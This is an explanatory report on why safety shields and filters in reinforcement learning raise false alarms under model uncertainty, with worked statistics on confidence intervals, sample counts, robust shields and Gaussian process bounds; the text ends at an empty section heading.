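# False alarms from model uncertainty in safe reinforcement learning exploration

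## What is safe exploration, and what counts as a false alarm?

Safe exploration is the branch of reinforcement learning that studies how agents can avoid accidents while they are still learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Mistakes do no damage in a video game, but they can break a robot, so a safe exploration method checks actions before the agent takes them and stops those that look dangerous. The check relies on an incomplete model of the environment, so it sometimes raises a false alarm, which means it stops an action that would have done no harm.

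### States, costs and the safety budget

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a marked spot behind three tyres without hitting them. The *state* is the car's situation at one moment, such as its position, heading and speed. An *action* is a driving command, which the car receives 60 times a second. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The car earns *reward* for getting to the goal and incurs *cost* for unsafe behaviour on the way.

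Treating a collision as negative reward would be simpler, but it would let an agent make up for collisions with successes elsewhere. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a task where an agent collects rewards near a simulated gravity well and has to avoid crashing into it. Despite a strong penalty for crashes, the final policy of an agent without any safety check was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes (an episode is one run from start to reset).

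Wendl and colleagues therefore keep cost separate from reward and cap it. The agent must maximise its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a *safety budget* *d*. Both totals give later steps slightly less weight than earlier ones. Other researchers, including Brorholt and colleagues, cap the probability of reaching an unsafe state instead. In either version, an action's *safety margin* is the distance between its true cost or risk and the limit.

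### Why safety is harder during learning

After learning, an engineer can examine the finished policy and refuse to deploy it if it fails. During learning, the policy keeps changing, and every version has to be safe, including the early ones based on the least data. Wendl and colleagues tolerate some poor driving during learning, which they measure by *regret*, the reward lost over all episodes compared with the best safe policy, but they apply the safety budget in each episode. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) points out that many methods called safe reinforcement learning build the cost into the training objective and aim for a safe final policy, without guaranteeing safety during learning.

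Caution also keeps the agent from collecting data it needs. To find out whether the gap between two tyres is wide enough, the car has to drive near it. Brorholt and colleagues say that safety during training competes directly with finding a good policy, and even a safe one, because an action that looks risky for lack of data may turn out to be the safer choice once the agent has tried it often enough.

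Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an early formal statement of the problem. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and chance transitions between states. Most exploration algorithms of the time favoured states that the agent had rarely visited, and their guarantees assumed that some policy leads from any state to any other, so that every mistake can be undone. That assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot return to its starting point after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel instead required that the agent could return home with a chosen probability whenever someone recalled it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, observed that common strategies still explored by acting at random or by taking an optimistic view of untried actions. Hard-coded rules, such as making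 a helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground, help only if the designers know in advance what can go wrong. Asking a human to approve risky actions creates a false-alarm problem, because an agent that cannot tell risky actions from harmless ones will ask more often than people can answer.

### Model uncertainty, noise and the confidence set

Suppose the car turns hard and ends up ten centimetres from where its model predicted. The wheels may slip a little differently each time, even under the same command. This is *noise*, also called aleatoric uncertainty, and recording more runs does not reduce it. Or the model may have the wrong value for the tyres' grip, which more runs would correct. This is *model uncertainty*, also called epistemic uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues write the next state as *f*(*s*, *a*) + *ω*, where *f* is a fixed but unknown function of the state and the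 action, and *ω* is a random disturbance. More data reduce the uncertainty about *f* but not the size of *ω*.

An estimate of model uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate. *SEVI* (2026), a study of learning on real robots, tested this on a USB plug insertion task by training models on 20, 100 and 200 recorded trajectories. The estimated uncertainty on the same 50 held-out trajectories fell consistently as the training set grew.

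A safety check can use such an estimate through a *confidence set*, which is the set of environment models that are plausible given the data. It is built to contain the true model with a stated probability. Wendl and colleagues start from a best prediction *μ* with an uncertainty *σ*, and include every model whose predictions lie within *βσ* of *μ*. A larger *β* allows for more doubt. The set protects the car only if the learned model is well *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

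*Pessimism* means judging an action by the worst model in the confidence set, and *optimism* means judging it by the best. Judging by the average model does not keep an agent safe. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a case in which the agent considers two environments equally likely, and a certain policy is unsafe under that belief but looks safe in the average of the two environments. Methods that guarantee safety therefore tend to rely on pessimism. The *certified safe set* consists of the states, actions or policies that pass the pessimistic test, which are those the agent can currently show to be safe.

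### Shields, safety critics and fallback policies

A *shield*, or *safety filter*, is a component that checks each proposed action and blocks or changes those it classifies as unsafe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed the idea for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The main drawback, they noted, is that someone must first supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

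A *safety critic* is instead a function learned from experience that predicts the future cost or risk of an action. The one in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) uses the current state and the proposed action to estimate the probability of a later failure. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues made their critic deliberately pessimistic and analysed the resulting trade-off between safety and policy improvement.

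When an alarm sounds, a *fallback policy* takes over, which is a cautious policy trusted to be safe. The race car's fallback policy came from a simulator and takes a conservative route that earns less reward.

### The four outcomes

Whether an action is safe usually depends on what the agent does next. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which two policies begin with the same action in the same state, but one meets the safety requirement and the other is certain to lead to a state the agent cannot leave. This report follows the shield of Brorholt and colleagues, who judge an action by assuming that the agent continues as safely as it can. An action is then safe if, in the true environment, the safest continuation stays within the limit.

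A false alarm occurs when an action is judged unsafe but meets the safety requirement in the true environment. A missed alarm is the opposite error.

| | Safe under the true environment | Unsafe under the true environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowed** | Correct permission | Missed alarm |
| **Blocked** | False alarm | Correct alarm |

Let *r* be the true risk of an action, *r*⁺ the highest risk that any model in the confidence set assigns to it, and *λ* the limit. A pessimistic shield blocks the action when *r*⁺ > *λ*, so it raises a false alarm when *r* ≤ *λ* < *r*⁺. It can miss an alarm only if *r* exceeds *r*⁺, which requires the true environment to lie outside the confidence set. Pessimism therefore makes missed alarms rare if the confidence set is reliable, but it allows false alarms in exchange.

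Brorholt and colleagues give an example in which the data put the probability that an action leads to an unsafe state between 10% and 30%, and the application permits at most 20%. A pessimistic shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% and allows it. If the true probability is 15%, the action is within the limit and the block is a false alarm. If it is 25%, the pessimistic shield is right to block the action and the optimistic shield misses an alarm. The shields disagree only because the limit falls inside the interval. With an interval of 10% to 18% both would allow the action, and with 22% to 30% both would block it.

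Papers differ on whether a false alarm is a false positive or a false negative. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) calls a needless intervention a false positive. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), a "positive" is an action classified as feasible, so a safe action that the critic rejects is a false negative.

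The share of safe actions that a filter refuses can differ from the share of its alarms that are false. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) count missed hazards and refused safe actions separately for a simulated ball that has to pass a block in a maze. They set three learned filters to accept about 2% of the hazardous actions, and the filters then refused between 16% and 32% of the safe ones. Because only 16.8% of the recorded actions were hazardous, roughly six in ten alarms are false for a filter that refuses 30% of safe actions.

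### A false alarm can be a reasonable decision

Whether a block is a false alarm depends on the action's true risk, which the agent does not know. Suppose the agent estimates the risk at between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A designer who cannot tolerate accidents should want the action blocked. If the risk later turns out to be 15%, the block was a false alarm, but it was still sensible.

Moldovan and Abbeel describe an even clearer case. An agent considers moving to a state from which it knows a way home exists. The way home goes through one of two other states, with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. Whichever environment is real, some policy would bring the agent back, so the move is safe by the definition above. Moldovan and Abbeel still regard it as intuitively unsafe, and rightly, since the agent would have to guess, so an alarm here would be false by that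 definition but justified.

Actions that a pessimistic shield labels "unsafe" have often just not been shown to be safe yet. Brorholt and colleagues note that their shield cannot distinguish an action shown to be risky from one for which the model is still too coarse. *SEVI* uses separate signals for predicted risk and model uncertainty. A gate that used both to decide when to intervene gave a better trade-off between safety and performance than one that used either alone.

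### Blocks that more data cannot remove

Some needless blocks have causes other than model uncertainty. A simple way to identify the cause is to repeat the check with the true model. If the check then allows the safe action, the false alarm came from uncertainty about the model, and more data could in principle remove it. If the check still blocks the action, the cause is the design of the check. Brorholt and colleagues do something similar in simulation, where they compute the same kind of shield from the true transition probabilities and use it as a benchmark.

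The fallback policy is one such cause. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare three filters that use a known model. Each lets the robot follow its own plan only if a prepared backup manoeuvre would still succeed, so a filter can reject a plan that is safe from start to finish because the backup would fail partway through. In one test, a robot has to travel down a narrow hallway to a goal while an obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup manoeuvre is to retreat into a pocket in the side wall. Two of the filters in effect checked whether the robot could retreat immediately or almost immediately. They used the robot's own controller on 28.8% and 55.3% of steps, and the robot never reached the goal. The third filter also considered switching to the backup later, up to ten seconds ahead. It used the robot's own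 controller on 87.5% of steps, and the robot reached the goal. All three filters had the same model and backup, so data can't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues add that a poor backup policy shrinks the region in which any of these filters can permit the robot's own plan.

A shield can also err because it doesn't account for the risk that the agent has already taken. Brorholt and colleagues base their shield on the current state alone, which keeps the computation manageable. As a result, it applies the same limit to a car that has driven carefully as to one that has already used up most of its budget. Wendl and colleagues avoid this by adding the cost so far to the predicted future cost and comparing the sum with the budget.

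Remembering the past does not solve the problem completely, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove with a five-state example. Chance first sends the agent to one of two states, each with probability one half. Both states offer a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. A policy that chooses the disastrous action in only one of the two states just meets the limit. A policy that chooses it in both is certain to end badly. The shield sees a single run and cannot observe what the agent would have done in the other state. If it allows the disastrous action in both states, it permits an unsafe policy, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. For every limit strictly between zero and one, Heck and colleagues show, there is an environment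 in which no shield can guarantee safety and also leave every safe policy alone. The conflict disappears when the limit is zero. (They too speak of pessimistic and optimistic shields, but they mean assumptions about the agent's choices on other paths; the environment is fully known.)

A filter is also limited by the information it receives. The filters that Mootz and colleagues tested work on a compressed description of the camera image, produced by a neural network called an encoder. To test what the encoders retain, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block stands, so that the same push is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. One encoder, trained to predict what happens next without any safety labels, produced almost identical descriptions of the two scenes. The filter that relied on it gave the same verdict on both scenes in every pair,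 and in 484 pairs it refused the push in both. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder's descriptions barely reflected where it stood, so more recordings would not help this filter tell the scenes apart as long as the encoder stayed the same. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels kept the information about the block, and the filter built on it gave the right verdict on both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

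## How does uncertainty make a safe action look unsafe?

The simplest learned model is a table that counts how often each action in each state led to each possible next state. These counts give an interval of plausible values for the probability of each outcome. A pessimistic shield uses the upper end of the interval for the probability of failure to assess an action. With little data, that upper end is high for every action, including harmless ones, and lowering it can take hundreds of trials.

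### An action that never fails

Suppose an action never causes a failure and the permitted risk is 1%. The shield has to work this out from the counts, for example with a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a probability. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, explain that the upper end of a 95% interval is the highest failure probability at which the agent would still have a 2.5% chance of seeing so few failures. If the failure probability were *u*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be (1 − *u*)ⁿ, so the upper end solves

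(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.025.

After ten trials without a failure, *u* is still 31%, and after 100 it is 3.6%. It reaches 1% once 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.025, which requires

*n* ≥ ln 0.025 / ln 0.99 = 3.6889 / 0.01005 = 367.04.

The shield therefore raises a false alarm until it has 368 trials, because 0.99³⁶⁷ is 0.02501, which is just too high, and 0.99³⁶⁸ is 0.02476, which is low enough.

The 2.5% comes from splitting the permitted 5% error equally between the two ends of the interval. A shield that needs only the upper end can assign the whole 5% to it, so the condition becomes 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 and the action passes after 299 trials.

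The interval is also more cautious than its stated 95% reliability implies. For an action that never fails, it always contains the true failure probability of zero, so its actual reliability is 100%. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that the Clopper-Pearson interval exceeds its stated reliability for many other probabilities too. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which concerns agents with unreliable sensors, still prefers Clopper-Pearson to the narrower Wilson interval, despite the more restrictive shield that results, because the Wilson interval can fall short of its stated reliability in small samples.

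Cruder formulas need far more trials. Hoeffding's inequality, which Meggendorfer and colleagues describe as the usual choice in this field, puts the upper end at the observed failure rate plus √(ln(2/0.05)/(2*n*)). Bringing that down to the same 1% limit for the same harmless action takes 18,445 trials, fifty times as many as with Clopper-Pearson. When Brorholt and colleagues used Hoeffding intervals in their shield, it sometimes failed to become precise enough to use its normal risk threshold. Even with a less demanding estimator, every action looked unsafe at the start of training, and the shield mostly had to choose the action that looked least dangerous until the first model update, after 1,000 episodes.

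### Many estimates at once

A real shield estimates many probabilities, and an error in any of them could let a dangerous action through. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, each action in each state could lead to any of the 100 states, which makes 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 possible transitions. If the interval for each transition's probability had a 5% chance of being wrong, up to 2,000 intervals would be wrong on average.

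The usual remedy is the union bound: the chance that at least one estimate is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a shield that learns its model from samples. To keep the total error at 5%, each of the 40,000 intervals may be wrong with probability 0.05/40,000 = 0.00000125, half of it at each end. The harmless action now passes when 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.000000625, so

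*n* ≥ 14.2855 / 0.01005 = 1,421.4,

or 1,422 trials. The increase is modest for 40,000 times as many estimates, because the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of estimates. But the agent needs these trials for each of the 400 pairs of state and action, which comes to 568,800 in total.

Knowledge of the environment reduces the number of trials needed. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that if the designer knows each action has only two possible outcomes, it is enough to estimate one of the two probabilities, since the other follows from it. That leaves 400 estimates, and the same calculation gives 964 trials. They also skip probabilities that don't affect the property in question. In their experiments, these changes and better intervals together cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

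These figures all assume that someone fixes the number of trials in advance and checks the result once. That suits a shield computed from a fixed dataset, as in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but an agent that keeps learning would check again after every batch of data. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues show in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that repeated checking breaks the guarantee. An action slightly above the limit will eventually look safe by chance, and a shield that keeps checking may accept it then. The problem affects both Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding intervals, and Kueffner and colleagues found the mistake in most earlier work on the subject.

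They propose *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that remain valid however often one checks the data. One of their sequences starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely. For a single estimate at 95% confidence, it accepts the harmless action as safe once 0.99ⁿ < 0.05/(*n* + 1), which first happens at 984 trials. This is almost three times the 368 trials needed when the data are checked only once. Across a set of benchmark models, their approach still needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous sound method.

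### Transitions that have never occurred

More trials without a failure push the upper end of the interval towards zero, but it never reaches zero. After a million such trials, it is 0.00037%. Even a risk this small adds up if the agent repeats the action many times. If *n* trials without a failure leave an upper end of *u*, the worst-case chance of another *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *u*)ⁿ, which is 2.5% by the definition of *u*. So however many trials the agent has completed without a failure, the worst-case risk of at least one failure over the same number of further uses is 97.5%.

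Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by asking whether a coin tossed forever will ever land heads. If heads has any chance at all, the coin is certain to land heads eventually. Otherwise it never will. An observer who has seen only a finite run of tails cannot tell which case holds, because the chance of heads might be very small.

One solution is to know in advance which transitions are possible, as Brorholt and colleagues assume. Another is to assume that every possible transition has at least a minimum probability *p*_min. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower ends of the intervals for all the outcomes the agent has seen. Once the sum exceeds 1 − *p*_min, too little probability remains for another outcome, and the shield can delete the unseen transitions from its model.

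Suppose *p*_min = 1% and the harmless action always leads to the same safe state. After 368 trials, the lower end of the interval for that state's probability passes 99%. The shield would then put the risk of failure at up to 1% without the *p*_min assumption, but the assumption reduces it to zero for any number of repetitions. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses a simpler count. The chance of missing a transition of probability *p*_min in *n* trials is (1 − *p*_min)ⁿ, so keeping that chance to at most *δ* requires *n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *p*_min). For *δ* = 5%, that is 299 trials if *p*_min is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

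The designer has to supply *p*_min and cannot confirm it from the data. Setting it too low means more trials and more false alarms, but setting it too high is worse because the shield may then rule out a real but rare hazard and fail to raise an alarm.

### Why a small safety margin delays the verdict

The agent needs 368 trials to show that an action is safe if the action never fails, and 555 if it fails once. Most safe actions carry some risk, so a failure during testing is common. An action with a true risk of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 31% chance of failing at least once in 368 trials.

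The delay grows quickly as the true risk approaches the limit. If an action fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, the shield cannot clear it after 7 failures in 1,400 trials but can after 8 in 1,600. If the action fails 0.9% of the time, the shield needs about 38,000 trials. The interval has to become narrower than the safety margin, and its width shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. Reducing the margin from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points therefore requires roughly 25 times as much data.

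An action with a risk of exactly 1% also meets the requirement, but collecting more data won't make the shield likely to accept it. The shield accepts it only if the interval misses the true value, which happens with probability at most 2.5% at any fixed number of trials. This matters because the most rewarding safe policy often uses most of the allowed risk. For example, a race car's fastest route past an obstacle usually passes close to it.

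### How error grows over a plan

A shield must also account for what may happen after the action. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a different state and action, and the agent has tried each step *n* times without a failure. The pessimistic shield sets all ten failure probabilities to their upper end, *u*, at once. If the limit on total risk is 1%, it accepts the plan only when (1 − *u*)¹⁰ ≥ 0.99, ignoring the correction for many estimates. That takes 3,671 trials of each step, ten times as many as a one-step plan needs.

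In environments with continuous states, such as positions and speeds, the errors can also feed on each other. The model predicts one step ahead, and its prediction becomes the starting point for the next. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on planning with learned models, gives the standard bound. Let *ε* be the largest error in a single step, and let *L* be the largest factor by which the learned model can stretch the distance between two starting points in one step. If the prediction is off by *e* now, then after the next step it is off by at most

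*L* · *e* + *ε*.

The first term is the old error after stretching, and the second is the new error. If the error starts at zero, the bound after *T* steps is *ε*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᵀ⁻¹), which equals *ε*(*L*ᵀ − 1)/(*L* − 1) when *L* is not 1. For *ε* = 0.01, the bound takes the following values.

| Steps | *L* = 0.9 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
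| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1.87 |

If an obstacle stays 0.5 away from the predicted path and *L* = 1.2, a shield that checks ten steps ahead allows for an error of 0.26 and accepts the plan. A shield that checks twenty steps ahead allows for an error of 1.87 and raises an alarm, although the obstacle and the one-step accuracy are the same. The error bound first exceeds 0.5 at step 14, and halving the one-step error postpones the alarm by only three steps.

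*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived an early bound of this type for models that predict probabilities. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), values of *L* above 1 are normal in tasks such as handling objects, where a small difference at contact can lead to a very different outcome. That paper avoids the repeated stretching by training a model to predict the distant state directly, but this becomes harder to learn as the horizon grows.

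*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) shows the effect in a simulated pendulum that a controller must keep upright. The controller uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It may try unfamiliar movements only if every plausible state at the end of its plan lies in a known safe region. With a one-step plan, the pendulum could barely leave that region. Four steps gave the best exploration. With five, the set of plausible end states was so large at first that the controller was too cautious, though longer plans did better once it had more data. These sets also grow faster when the plan fixes all its commands in advance, so the controller kept them smaller by planning to correct deviations along the way.

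Some of this growth comes more from the method of calculation than from real ignorance. A step-by-step worst-case calculation lets the environment change between steps. For example, it can combine too much tyre grip on the first bend with too little on the second, whichever is worse at each, even though the real car has the same tyres on both. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) removes this source of false alarms by drawing complete candidate environments from the model and following each one through the whole plan.

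Simply making a shield look less far ahead increases the risk. Brorholt and colleagues tested a shield that permits a 5% risk, with lookaheads from 6 to 200 steps. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or less, it learned to take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in an unsafe state. At 100 steps or more, it took the safe road every time. In the gravity-well task, extending the lookahead from 6 to 100 steps cut the final policy's risk from 47.1% to 4.0%, but also cut its reward from 24.61 to 8.27. At 200 steps, the risk was 1.5%, well below the limit, and the reward fell to 1.24.

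### A robust shield with a violation budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine these elements in a shield with a formal guarantee. They model the environment as a *robust Markov decision process*, in which each action has a set of possible transition probabilities rather than a single distribution. Here, the Clopper-Pearson intervals define that set. They then treat the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an imaginary adversary chooses the worst probabilities the intervals allow.

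The shield first computes *β* for every state, an upper bound on the probability of a violation if the agent acts as safely as it can and the adversary makes a violation as likely as it can. A state in which the violation has already happened has *β* = 1. For any other state, the shield computes the worst-case average of *β* over the next states for each action, and sets *β* to the lowest of these averages.

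During the run, the shield tracks a *violation budget*, the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. The budget starts at the permitted limit. With each action, the agent also assigns every possible next state a new budget of at least that state's *β*. The shield allows the action and these new budgets if their worst-case average does not exceed the current budget.

For example, suppose the current budget is 10%. An action leads to state B with a probability between 10% and 30%, and otherwise to state A. A is completely safe, while B has a *β* of 20%. The worst case is 0.3 × 20% = 6%, so the shield allows the action. The remaining 4 percentage points can be added to each state's budget, giving A 4% and B 24%. If B had a *β* of 40% instead, the worst case would be 12% and the shield would block the action.

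The budget also avoids the conflict in Heck and colleagues' five-state example, where the shield had no information about what the agent would have done in the other state. With a budget, the agent must commit beforehand by giving one of the two states a budget of 100% and the other a budget of zero.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove two main results. The first is *soundness*: if the true probabilities lie within the learned intervals, every policy that the shield allows respects the limit in the true environment. The second is *near-optimality*, which bounds the reward lost through false alarms. The idea of the proof is to take the best safe policy and make it acceptable to the shield by mixing it with a more cautious one. Suppose that in the worst case the best policy exceeds the limit by *D*, while the cautious policy stays below it by *κ*. If the agent follows the cautious policy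 with probability *w*, the mixture just meets the limit when

*w* · *κ* = (1 − *w*) · *D*, so *w* = *D* / (*κ* + *D*).

The excess *D* is at most *Tη* plus a term for how much the intervals overstate the risk of the safest behaviour. *T* is the number of steps before the agent switches to the cautious policy for good, and *η* is the largest difference between the true transition probabilities and any the intervals allow. With *T* = 50, *η* = 0.001 and the extra term at zero, *D* is at most 5%. At that value, if the cautious policy has a margin of 5%, *w* is one half, and the bound allows a loss of half the largest possible difference in reward. A margin of 20% reduces *w* to one fifth. The full bound also includes the reward lost by switching after *T* steps and any imprecision in computing *β*. More data reduce *η* and therefore the loss. As with single actions, tasks with little room below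 the limit need the most data.

### What happened with 10 to 20,000 samples

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on three simulated tasks, each in two versions. In the first, the agent keeps a video buffer filled without using the fast connection too often. The second is a 15 × 15 grid with bombs, where one move in ten slips. In the third, Pac-Man collects coins while avoiding a ghost. Coins do not affect safety, so they left them out of the shield's Pac-Man model, which reduced the model to 4,624 states.

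The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and an overall confidence of 95%. They compared the robust shield, with and without knowledge of which transitions were possible, against a shield that had the true probabilities and one that used the observed frequencies as point estimates, without intervals.

With too few samples, sometimes no robust shield could exist. In the version of Pac-Man where moves can slip, the intervals were so wide that even the safest policy exceeded the limit in the worst case. When the possible transitions were unknown, the agent also needed enough samples to rule out transitions it had not seen. With somewhat more data, the shield kept the agent well within the limit, but the reward was low. As the samples increased further, the reward approached that of the shield with the true probabilities.

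The shield with point estimates often earned high rewards from the start, but with small and moderate samples it frequently broke the limit because the estimates could be too low. For example, if an action's true risk is 5%, ten trials pass without a failure 60% of the time, and the point estimate is then zero.

The evidence that the shield meets the strictest limits comes mainly from the proof. Four of the six tasks allow a violation in up to half of all episodes, and only one version of Pac-Man (5%) and one version of the grid (1%) have much stricter limits. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used three random seeds and measured safety over 15 evaluation episodes per seed. By the Clopper-Pearson formula, 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a risk of up to 22%, and 45 such episodes with a risk of up to 7.9%. The tests can therefore reveal a shield that fails badly, as the one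 with point estimates did, but they cannot confirm that a shield meets a limit of 5% or 1%.

The implementation is also more restrictive than the theory. In theory, the agent can divide the budget among the next states as it likes. To simplify learning, the implementation raises every next state's budget by the same amount, up to 100%. In the example of Heck and colleagues, both states would receive 50%, and the agent could not assign all the risk to one of them. Some safe policies are therefore unavailable to the agent even with perfect data.

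All the samples came from a simulator that could start from any state and try any action, so they didn't have to be collected safely. A robot learning in the real world has to gather its 368 or 1,422 trials while the shield is already blocking the action.

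## How tight are the bounds from Gaussian processes?

With a table of counts, the agent learns about each action in each state separately, so it has to try each one hundreds of times. This is impossible for quantities such as speed or steering angle, which can take any value in a range. *Gaussian process regression* uses a trial at one value to help predict the results at similar values. It gives every point a predicted mean and standard deviation, which a safety check combines using a multiplier, *β*, that sets the width of the confidence set. Theory provides a value of *β* with a guarantee, but this value is often so large, and causes so many false alarms, that programmers guess one instead.

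### How one reading informs its neighbours

Suppose an engineer is tuning a robot's controller. Each point *x* is one setting, *f*(*x*) is its true performance score, and each trial gives a noisy reading of that score. Before any trials, the Gaussian process might predict a score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for every setting. The *kernel*, *k*(*x*, *x*′), specifies how strongly the scores of two settings are correlated. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−(*x* − *x*′)²/(2*ℓ*²)), which equals 1 for identical settings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the *length-scale* *ℓ*.

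Suppose the first trial gives a reading of 0.8 with negligible noise. For a setting whose correlation with the first is 0.9, the predicted mean becomes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the standard deviation falls to √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. For a setting with a correlation of 0.1, the mean becomes only 0.08 and the standard deviation stays above 0.99.

With many noisy readings, the same calculation takes matrix form:

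*μ*(*x*) = *k*ₓᵀ(*K* + *λI*)⁻¹*y*

*σ*²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − *k*ₓᵀ(*K* + *λI*)⁻¹*k*ₓ

Here *y* lists the readings, *k*ₓ lists the correlations between *x* and the settings tried so far, *K* contains the correlations among those settings, *λ* is the variance of the noise, and *I* is the identity matrix. The readings affect the mean but not the standard deviation, which depends only on where the agent took them. A surprising reading therefore does not increase *σ*, and if the kernel is wrong for the task, *σ* can be small where the prediction is badly wrong.

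### SafeOpt's safety test

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for the best setting while trying only those it can show to be safe. A setting is safe if its true score is at least some threshold *h*. The test takes two forms, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. The simpler one, popular in robotics, allows a setting only if

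*μ*(*x*) − *βσ*(*x*) ≥ *h*.

The original version computes this lower bound for settings already in the certified safe set. It then extends the set to neighbouring settings by subtracting from the bound the most the score could drop over the distance between them.

Suppose the mean is 0.5 above the threshold and the standard deviation is 0.2. With *β* = 2, the lower bound is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 above the threshold, and the setting passes. With *β* = 4, the bound is 0.3 below the threshold, and the test raises an alarm.

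More readings at the same setting would let it pass. Taking *n* of them raises 1/*σ*² from 25 to 25 + *n*/*λ*. With *β* = 4, the standard deviation has to fall to 0.125 for the setting to pass, so 1/*σ*² has to reach 64. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, each reading adds 4, so ten readings are enough, provided the mean doesn't change.

The agent is not allowed to take readings at a setting the test has flagged, so it has to learn from safe neighbours. This is why SafeOpt searches for settings whose readings could enlarge the safe set. Suppose a safe neighbour also has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the remaining errors at the two settings have a correlation of 0.9 under the model. Clearing the alarm then takes 19 readings at the neighbour, compared with ten at the flagged setting itself. If the correlation is below 0.78, no number of readings at that neighbour is enough.

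### Where β comes from

The bound has to hold at every setting at once and after every trial. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, derived the first multiplier with such a guarantee, but their formula has large numerical constants. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, improved it to the version that most analyses of SafeOpt now use:

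*β* = *B* + *R*√(2(*γ* + 1 + ln(1/*δ*))).

*B* is an upper limit on the complexity of the true function, measured by its *RKHS norm* (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that the kernel can build). The norm is large if the function changes a lot between settings that the kernel treats as similar. For example, a function that changes by 1 between two settings with a correlation of 0.9 has a norm of at least 2.2. If the correlation is 0.99, the norm is at least 7.1.

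*R* describes the size of the noise, and *δ* is the permitted probability that the bound fails anywhere. The *information gain* *γ* measures how much the readings could reveal about the function. It grows with the number of trials, so *β* grows too, although *σ* usually shrinks. The formula uses the largest information gain that any choice of settings could produce, which is hard to calculate.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced that maximum with a quantity computable from the settings actually tried. They tested the result on random functions with a norm of 2, using 50 readings whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. For *δ* = 1% and the squared exponential kernel, *β* was 4.45. The norm contributes 2 of this, and the noise and the data contribute the other 2.45. Demanding more certainty by reducing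 *δ* from 10% to 0.01% raised *β* only from 4.20 to 4.88, whereas each extra unit of the norm adds a full unit to *β*.

With the correct kernel, the true function stayed inside the bounds in all 10,000 runs for each of 50 random functions. At *δ* = 10%, the guarantee allows up to 1,000 failures per function, so a smaller *β* would have been enough for these functions. It might not be enough for others, because the guarantee has to cover the worst function within the norm limit, which a random sample is unlikely to include.

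### The heuristic and its failures

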